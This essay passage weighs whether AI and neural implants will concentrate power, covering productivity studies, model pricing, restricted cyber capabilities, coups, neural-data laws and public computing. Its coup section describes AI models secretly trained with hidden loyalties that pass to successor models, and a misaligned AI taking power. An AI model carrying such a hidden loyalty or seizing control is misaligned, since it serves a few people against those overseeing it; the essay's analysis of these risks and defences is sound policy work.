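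Drago and Laine concede that augmentation may concentrate capability among a few people. They expect AI to help more people reach the frontier of their fields, while the rewards there become more unequal. They answer that governments and companies would still have a reason to invest in people, because they would want to find the exceptional ones. This is a much weaker reason than needing a whole workforce, because a government could test children early and spend its money on a few, as some countries do in sport. Drago and Laine also call for redistribution and a sense of duty among the rich. That relies on the goodwill of powerful people, which they treat as unreliable in their own argument.

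Drago and Laine think wages could become more equal for a time if robots spread more slowly than AI, so that AI took over office work while people still did most physical work. They also think unemployed professionals might make society less stable.

### Whether AI narrows gaps between workers

Several studies have found that AI helps weaker workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar pattern among 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the AI, those who had scored below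 average improved by 43% and those above average by 17%.

In an experiment in Kenya, an AI adviser widened the gap between stronger and weaker small businesses. Nicholas Otis and colleagues let business owners consult the adviser by text message. It made no clear difference on average, but businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The struggling owners seem to have asked for help with harder problems, where the advice was less useful.

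Another widely reported paper claimed that AI nearly doubled the output of the best materials scientists and did little for the weakest. MIT said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data, so the paper shouldn't count as evidence that AI widens gaps.

The customer-support assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best human agents, and could suggest their methods to beginners answering the same kinds of question. The Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. Directing a team of AI agents is closer to the Kenyan task, so the narrowing found in customer support may not carry over.

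These studies also gave every participant with AI the same system, so they measure what happens when access is equal. Even strong evidence that a shared tool narrows gaps would be weak evidence about what happens when five people have a system that others can't get.

### Prices and open-weight models

Money already creates unequal access. TechRadar reported that OpenAI's researchers spent a median of $2,400 a day on coding agents in October. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000. An independent programmer can buy similar agents but could not afford to use them on anything like that scale.

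Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. After a year at the median rate, AI work that had cost $600,000 would cost $12,000. But by then OpenAI's researchers would be using better AI, and probably more of it. Cheaper AI can make everyone more productive without reducing *r*, the advantage of the people at the top.

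The newest systems might also become more expensive before they become cheaper. Drago and Laine cite a report that OpenAI planned to charge up to $20,000 a month for its most advanced agents, a price few individuals could afford.

Open-weight models limit how long a company can charge a high price for an ability that nobody else sells. Epoch AI estimates that the best of them trail the best models overall by about four months. The length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, so someone with an open-weight model might manage tasks about half as long as those the leading model can complete. If output were proportional to task length, *r* would be 2, and the five people with the best model would produce about 10% of the total. This is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that unequal computing power may matter more than unequal models.

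A four-month lead matters most where being first decides who benefits. Drago and Laine give scientific discovery and high-speed finance as examples. Finding a flaw in widely used software is similar, since an attacker only needs to find it before the defenders do. An AI company's own staff can also be more than four months ahead of the public, because they can use a model before its release. The lag would grow if the companies that publish strong open-weight models stopped, which they could do at any time.

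### Restrictions on dangerous capabilities

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cybersecurity level of its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

There is a good safety reason for this restriction. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps a criminal as much as it helps a bank, and early access lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same help. But the restriction can also concentrate power, because it gives OpenAI and its chosen testers abilities that other people lack, including the ability to find weaknesses in other people's systems.

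Both effects last only until open-weight models catch up. If those models matched Astra's cyber skills after four months, defenders would have about that long to prepare, and the privileged group would keep its advantage for about the same time. However, Epoch AI's estimate concerns general ability, and dangerous skills may spread faster or slower.

Drago and Laine worry that after a disaster, governments would make such restrictions permanent and much broader. They cite a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the state can stop anyone from using technology to cause mass destruction. They also cite the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a global body to approve the training of large models but concedes that centralisation could create a single point of failure.

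To avoid this, Drago and Laine propose making widespread AI less dangerous. Companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, cities could test wastewater for new diseases, and AI could help rewrite insecure software. They want governments to fund these defences on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. They add that a rogue AI would have a harder time taking over a world where many people had capable AI of their own, unless it could improve itself extremely quickly.

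Their case for wide access depends on these defences arriving in time. If a model could help a few people start a pandemic before hospitals and governments were ready, releasing it widely would be reckless, however evenly that distributed power. A company can widen access later, but it can't recall an open-weight model. Restriction is therefore easier to justify when it has an end date tied to progress on defences, and when someone outside the company helps decide who gets access.

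### Seizing power with AI

A person who wants to take over a country needs many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Leaders with AI staff and AI-controlled weapons would depend on far fewer people.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this argument in *AI-enabled coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. They describe three dangers:

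- **Open loyalty:** a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally.
- **Hidden loyalty:** someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him, and that model could pass its loyalty on to the later models it helped to build.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and have thousands of copies work on strategy, hacking and persuasion.

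A coup of this kind could happen long before AI does most economic work. It would require only that AI could do the jobs of people who might otherwise refuse to cooperate. Even if the economy still needed most people, a leader with a loyal AI army might force them to keep working.

Drago and Laine are less sure that AI makes coups easier. Fewer people would have to agree before an AI army acted, but its designers could write stricter limits into its software than human customs impose. For example, an army might be unable to move into the capital without a code from parliament. Whether such a limit protected anyone would depend on who could rewrite the software.

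The danger also depends on how much of their work armies and ministries hand over to AI, and on how far ahead the plotters' AI is. A four-month lead would probably not be enough to defeat a state with a loyal human army, but it could be if the army already ran on systems from the plotters' company.

One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt such a coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power, because they would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI did take power, augmentation would not preserve even the leader's agency for long.

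Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders examine models for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest capabilities with several independent groups. Governments could also buy military AI from more than one company. This would guard against a hidden loyalty in one company's AI, but not against a president whom every system had to obey. Stopping such a president would require systems that followed the law over presidential orders, and a court or parliament able to say what the law was.

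### Neural devices and the fear of a biological elite

Scholars argued about unequal enhancement long before chatbots. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the biologist Lee Silver imagined that rich families would improve their children's genes until humanity split into two classes, and eventually two species. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama feared that enhancement would undermine equal rights, because those rights rest on the idea that all people share the same nature.

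The philosopher Allen Buchanan was more optimistic. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he compared enhancements to literacy and mobile phones, which began with a few people and then spread. Some technologies become more useful as more people have them, and governments have a reason to subsidise those that make their populations more productive. Buchanan did not trust this process to work alone, so he and two colleagues proposed an international institute to promote the spread of useful inventions. As a last resort, it could override a company's patents if the company held an invention back.

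Buchanan's argument is weaker if AI comes to do most work. It depends on governments subsidising enhancement because they profit from productive citizens, and Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken that motive. Enhancements would then be most likely to reach most people before people's labour lost its value.

The philosopher Émile Torres, in The Nation, asks who would own the computers that ran uploaded minds, and who would be allowed to merge with AI. Torres answers that rich technologists would never let ordinary people join them, and points to the gated communities and bunkers these technologists already have. This prediction isn't very convincing for implants, because a company selling them would usually want more customers. A biological elite is also still hypothetical, because nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person think better.

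Concerns about ownership are harder to dismiss, because a person can have a device in her body without controlling it. Second Sight, an American company, gave more than 350 people implants that restored some vision. It ran short of money and stopped supporting the implants around 2020, and some users could no longer get repairs or upgrades. An implant linked to AI would also depend on models, servers and a subscription. Even if everyone had one, the few companies that ran these implants could raise prices, change how the implants worked or switch them off.

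### Pressure to adopt

Dean Ball, who favours merging, worries most that people won't be able to refuse it. He writes in Hyperdimensional that those who merge will probably outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", and that markets alone won't protect anyone who opts out. Although he is otherwise deeply sceptical of regulation, he expects that governments will have to intervene. According to Torres, the futurist Ray Kurzweil said more bluntly that people who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

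A small benefit could be enough to create this pressure. Suppose ten equally good candidates apply to manage a supermarket, and an implant lets a manager make 8% more purchasing decisions a day. If only one candidate has the implant, she gets the job. If all ten get one, each has the same chance of being hired as before, and all ten have taken the surgical risk. The employer gains 8% more decisions, which may be worth having, but the candidates would be better off if none of them could use an implant to get ahead.

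Ball quotes the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville, who observed that equality lets everyone hope for greatness but leaves them individually weak. Ball finds this reassuring, because extraordinary abilities will seem ordinary once everyone has them. But it also means people may have to keep buying upgrades just to keep up.

Software already creates some of this pressure. An engineer at the company that He and colleagues studied could have declined to use AI, but management had asked her to double her output, which she would probably have found hard without it. She could at least stop using the software when she changed jobs, whereas an implant in her skull would be much harder to stop using.

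### Laws on neural data and enhancement

American law on neural devices mostly concerns privacy. Pluribus News counted five state laws on neural data by mid-2026, in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. Delaware's legislature had passed a sixth bill, which the governor had not yet signed.

State laws give people different kinds of control over their neural data. The Colorado Sun (2025) explains that businesses in Colorado and Montana need a person's express consent before they collect or use her data. Before sharing it, they need separate consent or must let her opt out. California instead lets her restrict a business to what it reasonably needs for the product or service she requested, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). All three states require businesses to let consumers delete their data.

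The definitions also leave gaps. California's definition covers measurements of the brain, spinal cord and other nerves, but excludes information that a company infers from non-neural sources, so it doesn't apply to an app that infers anxiety from how someone types. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* points out, so it probably wouldn't cover a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm.

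Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026) recognises a right to mental and neural data privacy, and goes beyond data to recognise rights to freedom of thought and nondiscrimination. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) notes that two bills in Illinois would let individuals sue companies themselves, which would give such rules more force.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law covering neural data. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) explains that the main health-privacy law protects brain data collected in medical care but does not cover data from most consumer devices. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but this gives consumers narrower protection. Chile has gone further, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain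 data it had collected from a former senator.

Privacy laws do little about concentration and could even protect early leaders. Neuralink has already trained decoders on more than 50,000 hours of recordings. A new company that needs consent for every recording starts with far less data, and a right to delete data doesn't help it catch up. A right to move one's recordings to another company would address this more directly.

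UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology comes closer to addressing Ball's worry. According to UNESCO, its 194 member states adopted it in November 2025. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that the Recommendation urges governments to prohibit any direct or indirect pressure to use neural enhancement, and to prohibit enhancement that undermines equal opportunity. It also calls for broad access to neurotechnology and limits on using neural data to "nudge" people.

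The Recommendation isn't legally binding, and the United States, where Neuralink and Merge Labs are based, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. Indirect pressure would also be hard to prohibit. A court could punish an employer who ordered his staff to get implants, but the manager who lost to a candidate with an implant was never ordered to get one. To protect her, a law would have to stop employers from considering implants, much as some laws do with genetic test results. Employers could still reward the extra output without asking how someone achieved it.

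### What could keep capability widely shared

A person who can run an open-weight model on her own computer will still have AI to use if her AI company raises its prices or closes her account. She will probably pay more for each answer, though. Drago and Laine note that large providers keep their prices low by handling many people's requests together on the same expensive chips, which a home computer can't do.

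They also suggest confidential computing, which would let her rent chips in a data centre and check that the owner can't see her work. This would protect her privacy and give her control of more of her knowledge. But local and rented computing would leave most of the gap in the 100-person example, because the five could still pay for a hundred times as much of either.

Personal data rights involve a similar imbalance. An accountant might be able to sell access to her records, as Drago and Laine hope, but most people's data is worth little alone. If a company with a billion users shared $10 billion a year among them, each would get $10. People would have to bargain together, as workers do in a union, to get much more. A right to deletion also comes too late once a company has trained a model on the data, because deleting the original records doesn't change the model.

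Shared computing power addresses the larger gap, but only if there is enough of it. In the example, the five own 2,500 units' worth of computers and the 95 own 475. Someone would have to give the 95 another 2,025 units, more than four times what they own, to bring the five's share of total output down to half. Public projects are far from that scale. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025 for researchers, has 5,448 advanced chips, while Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 in one data centre that year. California has passed a law to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but is still far from building it.

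Public provision would go further by giving everyone access to a capable AI service, as governments now provide schools. Estonia began a programme in 2025 to give about 20,000 secondary-school students access to AI tools and train their teachers to use them. If the public service were nearly as good as the best private one, it would reduce *r* directly. A basic service would help people with their own work but would leave the top five far ahead.

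Public provision would also make people depend on the government, which could monitor what they asked or cut off its critics. Kulveit and colleagues raise the same objection to relying on public payments for income. An independent body could run the service, and users could have a legal right of access and a choice of several models, some open-weight. Courts and voters would need to be strong enough to enforce those protections, so they would be much easier to establish while governments and companies still needed most people's work.
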